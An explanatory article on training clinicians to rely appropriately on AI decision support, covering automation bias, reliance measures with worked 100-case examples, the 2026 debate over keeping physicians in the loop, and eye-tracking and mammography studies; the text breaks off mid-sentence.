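# Training clinicians to use AI decision support

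## What AI decision support asks of a clinician

AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, a risk score, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals use it to read mammograms, to spot polyps during a colonoscopy and to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots, about difficult cases. The output is usually right but sometimes wrong, and training in its use is any teaching or practice that aims to help doctors, nurses and other clinicians act on correct output and set aside errors.

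Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts older instruments such as laboratory analysers and monitors, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, with AI systems, which supply the interpretation. A doctor who sees a high potassium level must still work out what is wrong with the patient, whereas one who sees an output of "probable pneumonia" must judge a conclusion already drawn. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this in an issue brief as a shift from decision-maker to AI reviewer. It identifies a weakness in this arrangement, which assumes that people review machine output consistently and well when they do not always do so.

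### Four forms of support

An alert interrupts a clinician's work. For example, when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, a box may open with a warning that the drug interacts with the patient's blood thinner. The doctor must cancel the order, change it or override the warning before continuing. Alerts arrive unrequested and often in large numbers, so much of the skill lies in noticing the rare one that matters. In the doctoral thesis *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) observes that clinicians routinely disable or ignore alarms on monitoring devices, for reasons that include content that does not suit the case and interruptions to their work.

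A risk score, such as a sepsis score updated as new vital signs enter the record, is a number that doesn't point to a particular finding. A nurse who sees the score rise from 30 to 70 has to decide whether it warrants a second look, a blood test or a call to the doctor, and often has little to check the score against except the patient.

Software can also act as a second reader of images. It draws a box around a suspicious area on a mammogram, or outlines a possible polyp on the screen while the endoscope is moving. This is probably the easiest form of advice to check, because the clinician can look at the marked spot and judge it. Some clinicians see the marks from the start, while others see them only after reading the image themselves.

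A clinician who types a case into a language model receives a written answer, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan. A bad answer may result from a detail the clinician left out as well as from the model itself. To check the answer, the clinician has to consult the notes, a guideline or a colleague. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models as consultants in infectious disease, warns that users easily overlook confabulations, or plausible but invented statements. It anticipates harms such as starting antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with both HIV and a cryptococcal infection.

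In all of these arrangements, the clinician formally makes the decision, but Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) doubt that this always happens in practice. They argue that if no human could assess the factors behind a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, a clinician who adopts it has let the software decide, whatever the vendor calls the product. They call this decision substitution. In discharge planning, for example, an algorithm that works from the medical record may send a patient home for physiotherapy when he cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs that the record does not mention. If they are right, training can only help so much, because a course that teaches clinicians to check advice cannot give them the time or information they need to do so.

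### One X-ray and its possible outcomes

Suppose a 62-year-old woman with a cough has a chest X-ray. When the doctor opens the image, the software has drawn a box round a small pale spot in the upper right lung and labelled it "possible nodule". A nodule is a small rounded lump, sometimes an early cancer, and the next step would be a CT scan, which shows the lung in slices. The doctor must decide whether to order the scan because of the box.

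| | The spot is a nodule: the advice is right | The spot is the end of a rib: the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor accepts the advice** | The scan finds the nodule early | The patient has a needless scan and some anxious days (overreliance) |
| **The doctor rejects the advice** | The nodule goes on growing (underreliance) | The patient goes home without a needless scan |

Overreliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, which is called a commission error. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring AI advice when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. Goddard uses the phrase "errors of dismissal" for cases where the user ignores helpful advice. In this example underreliance does the greater harm, since a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary scan. If the advice were instead a false "no abnormality", overreliance would do the greater harm. A training programme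 that taught doctors only to distrust the software would therefore reduce the harm from overreliance but increase the harm from underreliance.

The table leaves out omission errors, in which a doctor misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the same X-ray, with the same box, could also show a thin rim of air between the left lung and the chest wall, the sign of a partly collapsed lung. The software is designed to detect nodules, so it marks nothing there. The doctor studies the box, decides whether it marks a nodule, and closes the image without noticing the air. This can happen whether or not the box is right, and whether or not the doctor accepts it. Goddard's definition also includes users who follow an explicit but false all-clear.

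Under that definition, the missing mark must have caused the error. Doctors also overlook collapsed lungs without any software, so to blame the missing mark, a researcher has to know how often doctors miss the same collapse when they read the same film alone.

### Why the errors happen

Overreliance and underreliance describe what a clinician did with advice. One proposed cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without adequately weighing other evidence. For example, a doctor might see the box the AI drew, glance at the spot inside it and order a scan without opening last year's film, which clearly shows that the same spot is the end of a rib.

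Complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. For example, a doctor might stop searching the unmarked parts of the lungs after the software has caught every nodule for months. AHRQ notes that high reliability encourages complacency, so a good system can leave its users poorly prepared to catch its few failures.

Decision bias is the broader term for any systematic distortion of judgement. Examples include anchoring on the first answer seen and seeking only evidence that confirms it. Researchers often class automation bias as a decision bias, but a decision bias need not favour the machine. A doctor who already suspects cancer may accept a box drawn by the AI because it agrees with that suspicion, and so fail to question their own belief.

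A clinician can accept an AI's error without being careless. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that although complacency often seems the natural explanation when people do badly with automation, the cause may instead be how people decide under uncertainty, which varies with the case, the user's skill and the design of the system. For example, a doctor might check a spot flagged by the AI against an old X-ray, study it for a minute, remain unsure and order a scan. If the spot turns out to be a rib, that is overreliance by definition, yet the doctor neglected nothing. The doctor would need to become better at reading X-rays, which a lecture on vigilance would not achieve.

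Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and complacency and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for the user's attention. Automation bias, on their analysis, depends on similar processes and is not only a mistake in weighing evidence. The difference still matters for training, because a doctor who never looks at the old film needs a different lesson from one who looks at it and believes the box anyway.

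Training should teach clinicians calibrated reliance, which means relying on the AI more or less depending on how likely it is to be right on the case at hand. Suppose the software reads 90 of 100 X-rays correctly and a doctor working alone reads 80 correctly. A doctor who always accepts the software's advice will be right on 90, which is 10 more than by always ignoring it. If the two make their mistakes independently, the doctor will correctly read 8 of the 10 X-rays that the software gets wrong, so a doctor who always knew which reading to trust would be right on 98. No doctor can do this perfectly, and one who overrules the software at the wrong times can end up right on fewer than 90.

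In Sánchez's account of calibrated reliance, the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician defers to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as ends of a continuum, not as types of clinician he has observed. His uncalibrated end covers only deference, but a clinician who dismisses every output without reading it is just as badly calibrated.

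To judge which cases the software handles well, a clinician needs a mental model of it, which is a working understanding of what it can do, how it behaves and where it fails. A clinician with a useful mental model of the X-ray software might know that it searches only for nodules, finds most of them, often marks the ends of ribs by mistake and ignores collapsed lungs. The most valuable part of a mental model is the error boundary, the line between the kinds of case an AI gets right and the kinds it gets wrong.

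A clinician can have a sound mental model of the software without achieving calibrated reliance, which depends on how they act on its output. A doctor may be able to recite the software's weaknesses and still follow its advice to order an unnecessary scan at four in the morning. Calibrated reliance also requires clinicians to compare the software's reading with their own, so they must still be able to read the film. This makes deskilling a concern, because clinicians who rely on a system to perform a task can lose the skill to do it themselves.

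### Origins in aviation and process control

Most of this vocabulary is older than AI in hospitals. It came from psychologists and engineers who studied cockpits, ships and industrial plants, where automated systems took over routine work and left people to supervise those systems.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

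Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which are often frequent because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients on a hospital's wards have sepsis, and an alarm catches 9 of them but also sounds for one in ten of the 990 patients without sepsis. There are then 99 false alarms and 9 true ones, so only one alarm in twelve is genuine. Staff who learn to ignore the alarm are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will sometimes ignore a genuine alarm. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it, and they argued that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. Training clinicians does not correct a fault in the product.

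The term "automation bias" came out of aviation research. Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, were using it by 1996, though Goddard credits a 1999 paper by Skitka and colleagues. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, shows how the group counted omission and commission errors. Students flew simulated flights on a computer, where they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and responded to points on a map. An automated aid prompted them when something needed action. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. Students made an omission error if they missed an event because the aid failed to prompt them, and a commission error if they followed a prompt that the gauges contradicted. A second group flew without the aid, so that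 the researchers could compare how often people missed the same events with and without it.

Skitka's group also asked why people would follow a prompt when reliable gauges contradicted it. People might act on the prompt without checking the gauges, or they might see the contrary reading and discount it. Anyone designing a course for doctors has to consider both possibilities, because a habit of checking would correct only the first.

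Medicine was slow to take up the concept of automation bias. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) systematically reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on health care. They included 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved. They reported that users' experience, trust and confidence affected automation bias, as did workload, task complexity and time pressure. They listed measures that might reduce it, including training, emphasizing users' accountability, changing where advice appears on the screen, attaching up-to-date confidence levels to each output, and providing information instead of a recommendation.

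The evidence behind that list was thin. In a thesis containing a fuller version of the review, Goddard found few studies designed to examine the effect of wrong advice. Most had observed it while studying something else, and they rarely stated how reliable the software was. Much more research concerned disuse. In a pooled analysis of four health-care studies, wrong advice from the software raised the risk of a wrong decision by an estimated 26%, but those studies dealt with printed readings of heart tracings and with electronic drug orders. The review is best read as history, since it established automation bias as a problem for medicine before image-reading networks and language models were used in clinics.

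Researchers have disagreed about whether training helps against automation bias. Goddard and colleagues counted it among the things that can reduce the bias. A year earlier, Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. These conclusions may be compatible, because a measure can make an error rarer without preventing it. "Training" can also refer to different things. It can mean onboarding, which is structured teaching about a particular AI system before its first clinical use. It can also mean practice on cases with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs inserted on purpose, or drilling in cognitive forcing, a step that makes users think before accepting advice, such as recording their own answer first. The important question for patients is which of these kinds of training lead clinicians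 to accept good advice and reject bad advice. A written test about AI cannot answer it, because passing the test does not show how a clinician will decide on a real case.

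## How to measure whether reliance is appropriate

Agreement with an AI is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. A doctor who agrees with the software on 95 of 100 chest X-rays may have read most of them correctly without help, or may have accepted every mistake the software made. To find out which, a researcher needs to know what the doctor would have decided without the advice.

### Answering twice

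The usual experiment has three steps:

1. The clinician studies a case and records an answer alone.
2. The AI's advice appears.
3. The clinician answers again, and may keep the first answer, adopt the AI's or give a new one.

The clinician answers a case, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The researcher knows the correct answer, for example from a biopsy, and so can tell whether a change of mind was a correction or a mistake. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence as typical of research on AI-assisted clinical decisions, though some studies make the first answer optional.

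*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used the same design outside medicine, in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the guesses of two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion (underreliance) and let the AI mislead them in 1.7%. Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one of the two AI systems repeated the team's own wrong answer, a problem hidden by the low overall figures.

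A drawback of this design is that writing down an answer first may change how people treat the AI's advice. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from photographs before seeing an AI's diagnosis, as a form of cognitive forcing meant to reduce overreliance. Such an experiment may therefore underestimate overreliance on software that shows its advice as soon as the image opens.

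Clinicians can also change an answer on a second look without any advice. A control group that answers twice without seeing the AI's advice would show how often that happens.

### Measures of reliance

Advice can correct a clinician only when the clinician is wrong and the AI is right, and can mislead only when the clinician is right and the AI is wrong. Two proportions describe what happens in these cases:

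- **a** is the share of helpful corrections accepted. If a doctor misreads ten films that the AI reads correctly, and switches to the right answer on six of them, a is 0.6.
- **b** is the share of harmful advice accepted. If the doctor reads ten films correctly that the AI misreads, and switches to the wrong answer on five of them, b is 0.5.

A low a means underreliance and a high b means overreliance. Max Schemmer and colleagues published an equivalent pair of measures in 2023. Their "relative AI reliance" equals a. Their "relative self-reliance" equals 1 − b, the share of cases in which a person who was right keeps the right answer after receiving wrong advice. A perfect user scores 1 on both measures.

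For numerical judgements, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the software puts it at 60%, and the nurse moves to 30%. The nurse has moved 10 points across a 40-point gap, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the nurse ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight can't be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice.

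Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was right. Turchi and colleagues found that it rose from 0.10 to 0.14 when the software revealed its information in stages instead of all at once, particularly among novices. They had expected the staged version to reduce reliance. With ten participants, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it was real, the specialists could have accepted more correct advice, more incorrect advice or both.

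None of these measures records whether the clinician checked anything. Experiments on process control, however, have also scored how much of the relevant information people look at before they act.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Take again a clinician who is right in 80 of 100 cases and an AI that is right in 90, with independent errors. The cases divide as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
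|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 18 | 2 |

If the clinician keeps the right answer whenever the two agree on it, and never finds it when both are wrong, then:

final accuracy = 72 + 18a + 8(1 − b)

The second assumption is slightly pessimistic, because teams in the trivia tournaments reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AI had started with it.

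With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the clinician ends up right in 72 + 10.8 + 4 = 86.8 cases. If a course on the dangers of AI halves b to 0.25 but also makes the clinician more reluctant to accept good advice, so that a falls to 0.4, the clinician ends up right in 72 + 7.2 + 6 = 85.2 cases. The clinician therefore makes more mistakes than before, even though overreliance has halved.

This happens because the AI can correct the clinician in 18 cases but mislead them in only 8. Each percentage-point drop in a means 0.18 fewer correct cases, while each point drop in b means 0.08 more. So b must fall by 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 points to offset each point lost from a. The course lowered a by 20 points, so b would have had to fall by 45 points, from 50% to 5%, to break even. Reporting only the fall in b would have made the course look successful.

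The ratio of 2.25 depends on the clinician's and the AI's errors being independent, which is doubtful in practice because a blurred film is hard for both. If both were wrong in 8 cases instead of 2, with the same overall accuracies, the AI alone would be right in 12 cases and the clinician alone in 2, so b would have to fall by six points for each point of a.

Counting right answers also gives every mistake the same weight. Per 100 cases, the course caused 3.6 more missed corrections and prevented 2 harmful acceptances, so it was worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does more than 1.8 times as much harm as missing a correction. That could be true for a drug-dosing system whose errors are dangerous overdoses, but it probably isn't for the X-ray software, because accepting one of its false nodules usually leads to a needless scan.

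### Choosing the comparison

Wrong advice appears more or less harmful depending on what the researcher compares it with. In the example, before the course, the clinician is right in 80% of cases without advice, in 92% when the advice is right and in 40% when it is wrong.

Comparing wrong advice with no advice gives a drop of 40 points, which is the harm from the AI's errors. Comparing wrong advice with right advice gives a drop of 52 points, because it also counts the 12-point benefit of right advice. The larger drop shows how strongly the clinician's decisions follow the software, but it overstates the harm. A trial among AI-trained physicians used the second kind of comparison. Both groups received advice, and only one group's advice contained errors.

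Neither comparison shows whether clinicians gave the advice extra weight because it came from a machine. To test this, the researcher has to present the same wrong information from another source, such as a colleague's note saying "possible nodule, right upper lobe". If clinicians are right in 40% of cases with either source, they are deferring to advice in general or anchoring on the first suggestion they see, and a course about the weaknesses of AI would address the wrong problem. If they are right in 40% of cases with the AI advice but 60% with the colleague's note, the 20-point difference is due to the advice coming from software.

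A study of training needs an untrained group for comparison, and both groups should receive correct advice on some cases and wrong advice on others. If all the advice were wrong, participants who had learned to always reject it would score best.

### Tests in which half the advice is wrong

Researchers who study overreliance need errors to observe. If a tool errs in 2% of cases, a doctor who reads 50 films will meet about one error, and may misread that film unaided anyway. Seeding errors into half the cases solves this problem, but it can reverse the apparent effect of training. The imaginary course gives these results:

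| Share of cases the clinician gets right | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with right advice | 92% | 88% |
| Cases with wrong advice | 40% | 60% |
| Test with half the advice wrong | 66% | 74% |
| Tool that is wrong in 10% of cases | 86.8% | 85.2% |

The course improves accuracy by 8 points on the test but lowers it by 1.6 points on the ward, where the tool errs in one case in ten. The clinician behaves the same way in both settings, and the results differ only because the mix of cases does. With these figures, the course improves accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than one case in six.

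The test also makes the AI look harmful, since 66% is well below the 80% that the clinician achieves alone. A test in which half the advice is wrong can show how people respond to errors and which of two training methods leads to fewer harmful acceptances, but not how often a real tool will mislead its users or whether having the tool is better than not having it. To work out the effect at a realistic error rate, readers need separate results for right and wrong advice, and they need to know how reliable the tool is.

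Even that calculation assumes that people react to advice in a test as they do in practice. Doctors who notice that every other answer is wrong will presumably grow suspicious, so a test may understate how readily they would accept a rare error after months of reliable advice. Laboratory studies may also overstate overreliance. Turchi and colleagues cite an argument by Zhang and colleagues that long, uninterrupted runs of decisions encourage complacency. The specialists in Turchi and colleagues' study expected to consult an AI mainly on difficult cases, at a slower and more irregular pace than in the experiment.

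### When the AI is more accurate than the clinician

In the 100-case example, the clinician who uses judgement is right in 86.8 cases, fewer than the AI's 90. In 26 cases, either the AI or the unaided clinician is right but not both, and the AI is right in 18 of those (69%). A clinician who knows only that the AI disagrees should therefore usually defer to it.

Overruling the AI helps only if the clinician can tell its errors from its correct answers. Before the course, the clinician overruled the AI in 50% of the cases where only the clinician was right and in 40% of those where only the AI was right. The first rate was 1.25 times the second, but it would have to be more than 2.25 times the second for the clinician and AI together to be more accurate than the AI alone. After the course, the rates were 75% and 60%, so the ratio was still 1.25. The course made the clinician more sceptical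 of the AI but no better at recognising its errors.

Suppose a different course taught the clinician that the software often mistakes the ends of ribs for nodules. If the clinician then overruled 75% of the harmful advice but only 20% of the helpful corrections, final accuracy would be 72 + 14.4 + 6 = 92.4, higher than that of the clinician or the software alone.

Calibrated reliance on a more accurate AI means accepting its advice by default and overruling it only for a specific reason, such as an old film the software has not processed or a known weakness, rather than a vague sense of disagreement. The AI's confidence score may not help much with this decision. Gor and colleagues found that when players and AI disagreed in the trivia tournaments, choosing the answer by reported confidence worked little better than chance.

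As AI improves, clinicians must be much more selective in overruling it to do better than the AI alone. If the AI were right in 98% of cases and the clinician still in 80%, with independent errors, the clinician would have to overrule harmful advice at more than 12 times the rate of helpful corrections. All these figures apply only to the task on which the AI was measured, so a clinician using an accurate nodule detector still has to check for a collapsed lung.

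### The dispute over human involvement

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, took this reasoning further in a *JAMA* essay with Abe Baker-Butler and Neal and Vinod Khosla. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that language models already surpass doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. Once an AI is consistently better at a task, they say, a doctor who tries to correct it will probably make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, perhaps a great deal, by 2030. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and also has a stake in OpenAI.

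Much of the essay's case rests on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved on people alone when the people had been better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI had been better. The 100-case example shows the same pattern, with the combination at 86.8, the clinician at 80 and the AI at 90. The essay attributes the shortfall to deskilling and to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even when people know it is more accurate. Algorithm aversion would appear in the formula as a low value of a.

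Physicians Practice (2026) reports that in 461 real patient cases at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, an AI system gave optimal treatment recommendations 77.1% of the time, against 67.1% for physicians. The two differed in 199 cases. In 111 of those, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful, and Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* reports that the physician's was the inferior one in 71 and the AI's in 40. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, so we can't tell from these figures whether they rejected the advice or never saw it. Calculating a or b would also require the physicians' answers from before the advice, which the figures don't include.

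The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that physicians have to remain in the loop and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he also objected that many of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments and that not all of them support the thesis. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies found doctors did as well as AI or better.

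That same week, the AMA released *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework that makes physicians responsible for weighing competing risks, fitting decisions to each patient's goals and intervening when technology fails a patient. It doesn't mention the essay or settle the narrower question of whether doctors who overrule a more accurate system are right often enough to justify doing so. A doctor could keep every responsibility on the AMA's list and still do best to accept the software's reading of a film.

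Robert Wachter, a physician whose book prompted Emanuel to study the subject, takes a position between the two. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* quotes Wachter (2026) as agreeing that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He thinks the essay neglects what physicians contribute beyond diagnosis and choosing treatment. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that any such contribution must outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping the physician involved. The meta-analysis gives them good reason to demand evidence that human review helps, but an average over past experiments cannot show how well clinicians would do after learning where a particular system fails.

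### The case against reliance measures

These calculations assume that the clinician and the AI answer the same question and that the clinician either accepts or rejects the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that clinical work often doesn't fit these assumptions. They group the usual measures under the acronym TRAP, for trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, and describe four ways these measures can mislead.

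Counting how often clinicians accept or reject advice does not capture partial reliance. A doctor might adopt the antibiotic that an AI recommends but choose another dose, or think of a new diagnosis while reading a wrong one. The AI may also be used differently in a study than on the ward. Advice that doctors consider carefully in a study may be useless in a hospital where it appears only after they have entered the order.

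The AI's task may be only a small part of what the clinician is trying to achieve. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a wrong diagnosis from the AI, which an experiment would count as misleading, might prompt a test or an early follow-up visit that helps the patient. Clinicians may also find uses for AI that its designers did not plan, such as showing an explanation to a patient or justifying a decision to a colleague.

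The dental study supports part of this critique. One senior clinician objected that in practice he would see the patient and ask about braces, smoking and age, which he could not learn from the photographs. Still, *Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper that draws on its authors' own projects and selected literature. It does not test whether other measures would better predict patients' outcomes, and the fact that wrong advice might prompt a useful test does not show that it usually does.

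The paper supports keeping reliance measures, which it accepts can be meaningful in simple situations. It proposes that researchers first decide which behaviour to measure, then build the most realistic setting they can for it. Radiologists could write their findings in free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of clicking to accept or reject a label. Simulated consultations and team meetings could show whether AI helps people communicate. Studies could follow clinicians' later actions and final goals, and researchers could involve clinicians throughout a tool's development, including in trials of working prototypes.

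They also warn against applying results from one role of AI to another, such as from a question-answering assistant to a bedside alarm. A course that lowered b among radiologists using a second reader would therefore need to be tested again among nurses using a sepsis score. For the woman with the possible nodule, a realistic test of training would record whether the doctor agreed with the box, whether the doctor opened last year's film, what the report said and whether the patient had a scan she did not need.

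## How wrong advice changes clinical decisions

A doctor can go wrong at several points between seeing bad advice and acting on it. Suppose the X-ray software has drawn its "possible nodule" box round the end of a rib. An error could then develop like this:

1. The doctor studies the box and gives the rest of the film, or last year's film, less attention than usual.
2. The label becomes the doctor's starting point, so that "What is this spot?" turns into "Is there any reason to think it isn't a nodule?"
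3. The doctor sees that the spot runs into the rib but gives that fact too little weight.
4. Because the software seems to agree, the doctor orders the scan with more confidence than the film justifies.

Any of these steps alone may cause the error. The first is central to the attentional account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which traces both automation bias and complacency to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, so neither seniority nor working in a team guarantees protection.

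Researchers can test part of this account with an eye tracker, which records where a clinician looks but not whether the clinician took in what was there. Most studies of AI advice record only the final answer, so researchers must infer the steps that led to it.

### Where attention goes

When software misses a cancer, it draws no box for readers to anchor on, so studying its misses comes close to isolating the first step. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with commercial software that marked suspicious regions. The researchers chose a set with many of the software's mistakes: 14 cancers that it missed and 14 mammograms without cancer that it marked.

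On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software, or from 10 cancers to between five and six. Their eyes also paused less often on these films, falling from 0.47 times a second alone to 0.44 with the software. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that "reduced search effort" led to undetected lesions.

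However, the eye movements changed by only about 6%, while the number of missed cancers roughly doubled. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and judged it harmless because it wasn't marked, which would be an error in weighing evidence more than in searching for it.

Readers unexpectedly made fewer false alarms on cancer-free films when the software had wrongly marked them. Specificity, the share of these films that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of ten readers marked a suspicious area without the software. The software put three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers then marked anything. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

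Both results could also have occurred because the readers became less willing to call women back in the second round, whatever the software showed. This would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The study cannot rule this out because it had no group that read the films twice without AI. The readers also had little experience with AI, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 films, far more often than a screening clinic could tolerate.

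Taib and colleagues advise vendors to set the software's threshold so that it misses as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false marks. They add that this shouldn't mean more marks. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds on films with no marks to 34 seconds on films with four or more. The two aims conflict because the usual way to make software miss fewer cancers is to let it mark more.

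Intensive-care doctors looked more closely when AI advice was unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 doctors through simulated cases with a mannequin patient, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed the patient and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation and could change the doses. The researchers had made up the recommendations, some safe and some unsafe.

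The doctors' eyes fixed on the AI screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation rather than the explanations beside it. This increased attention to bad advice is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's account, because the doctors had already chosen their own doses and could see at once that the AI's were different. They also had only one patient to treat, so little else competed for their attention.

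Looking longer didn't clearly protect the doctors from unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong link between the number of fixations and the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards a recommendation. For vasopressors, the doctors' final doses were 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from the safe ones. For fluid, their final doses were about as far from the unsafe recommendations (155 ml an hour) as from the safe ones (171 ml an hour). These distances depend partly on how extreme the researchers made each recommendation, so they don't measure the harm the advice did. With only 19 doctors, who averaged 3.6 years in intensive care, the study could also have missed a moderate link between looking longer and resisting unsafe advice.

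### How far a suggestion pulls the answer

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on AI and automation bias in radiology, recorded the final ratings that 27 radiologists gave to 50 mammograms. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly harmless to highly suspicious and guides what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram was shown with a category that appeared to come from an AI system, though the AI was simulated. The suggested categories were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

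| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced (11)** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced (11)** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced (5)** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience helped only when a suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, misrated more than half of the films. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic would mean needless tests and biopsies.

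These falls overstate the harm that wrong advice does, because they compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with unaided reading. The first ten suggestions were also correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust a system that then failed on 30% of films. The experiment is therefore a fair model of software whose performance suddenly gets worse, for instance after an update.

The results are consistent with anchoring, since the ratings moved towards the suggested category, but they would look the same if the radiologists had barely examined the films. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, shows that average reading time fell as the experiment went on. The radiologists may have been checking less, or just growing more familiar with the program.

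Doctors and software can also make the same mistake separately. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, 260 in total. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, the assistant still produced diagnoses, but the doctor did not see them.

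The assistant's leading diagnosis was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (56.9%). It was also wrong in 47 of the unassisted consultations, where doctors saw no advice, and the doctor's diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40.4%). A trial with only the assisted group would have counted all 29 matches as overreliance, even though some sets of symptoms point both doctors and software to the same wrong disease.

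After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% CI, −2.7 to 36.8; P = .09). An effect of that size would be serious, but the trial had too few wrong suggestions to establish whether it exists.

### Contrary evidence and confidence

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases as text. The text described the imaging findings, so the residents did not have to search images for them. Each case included a line with the AI's estimate of cancer risk. Two radiologists had agreed on the correct answer for every case. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that fitted their answer and one with an estimate 33 to 80 points away from it. Each resident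 saw only one version of a case.

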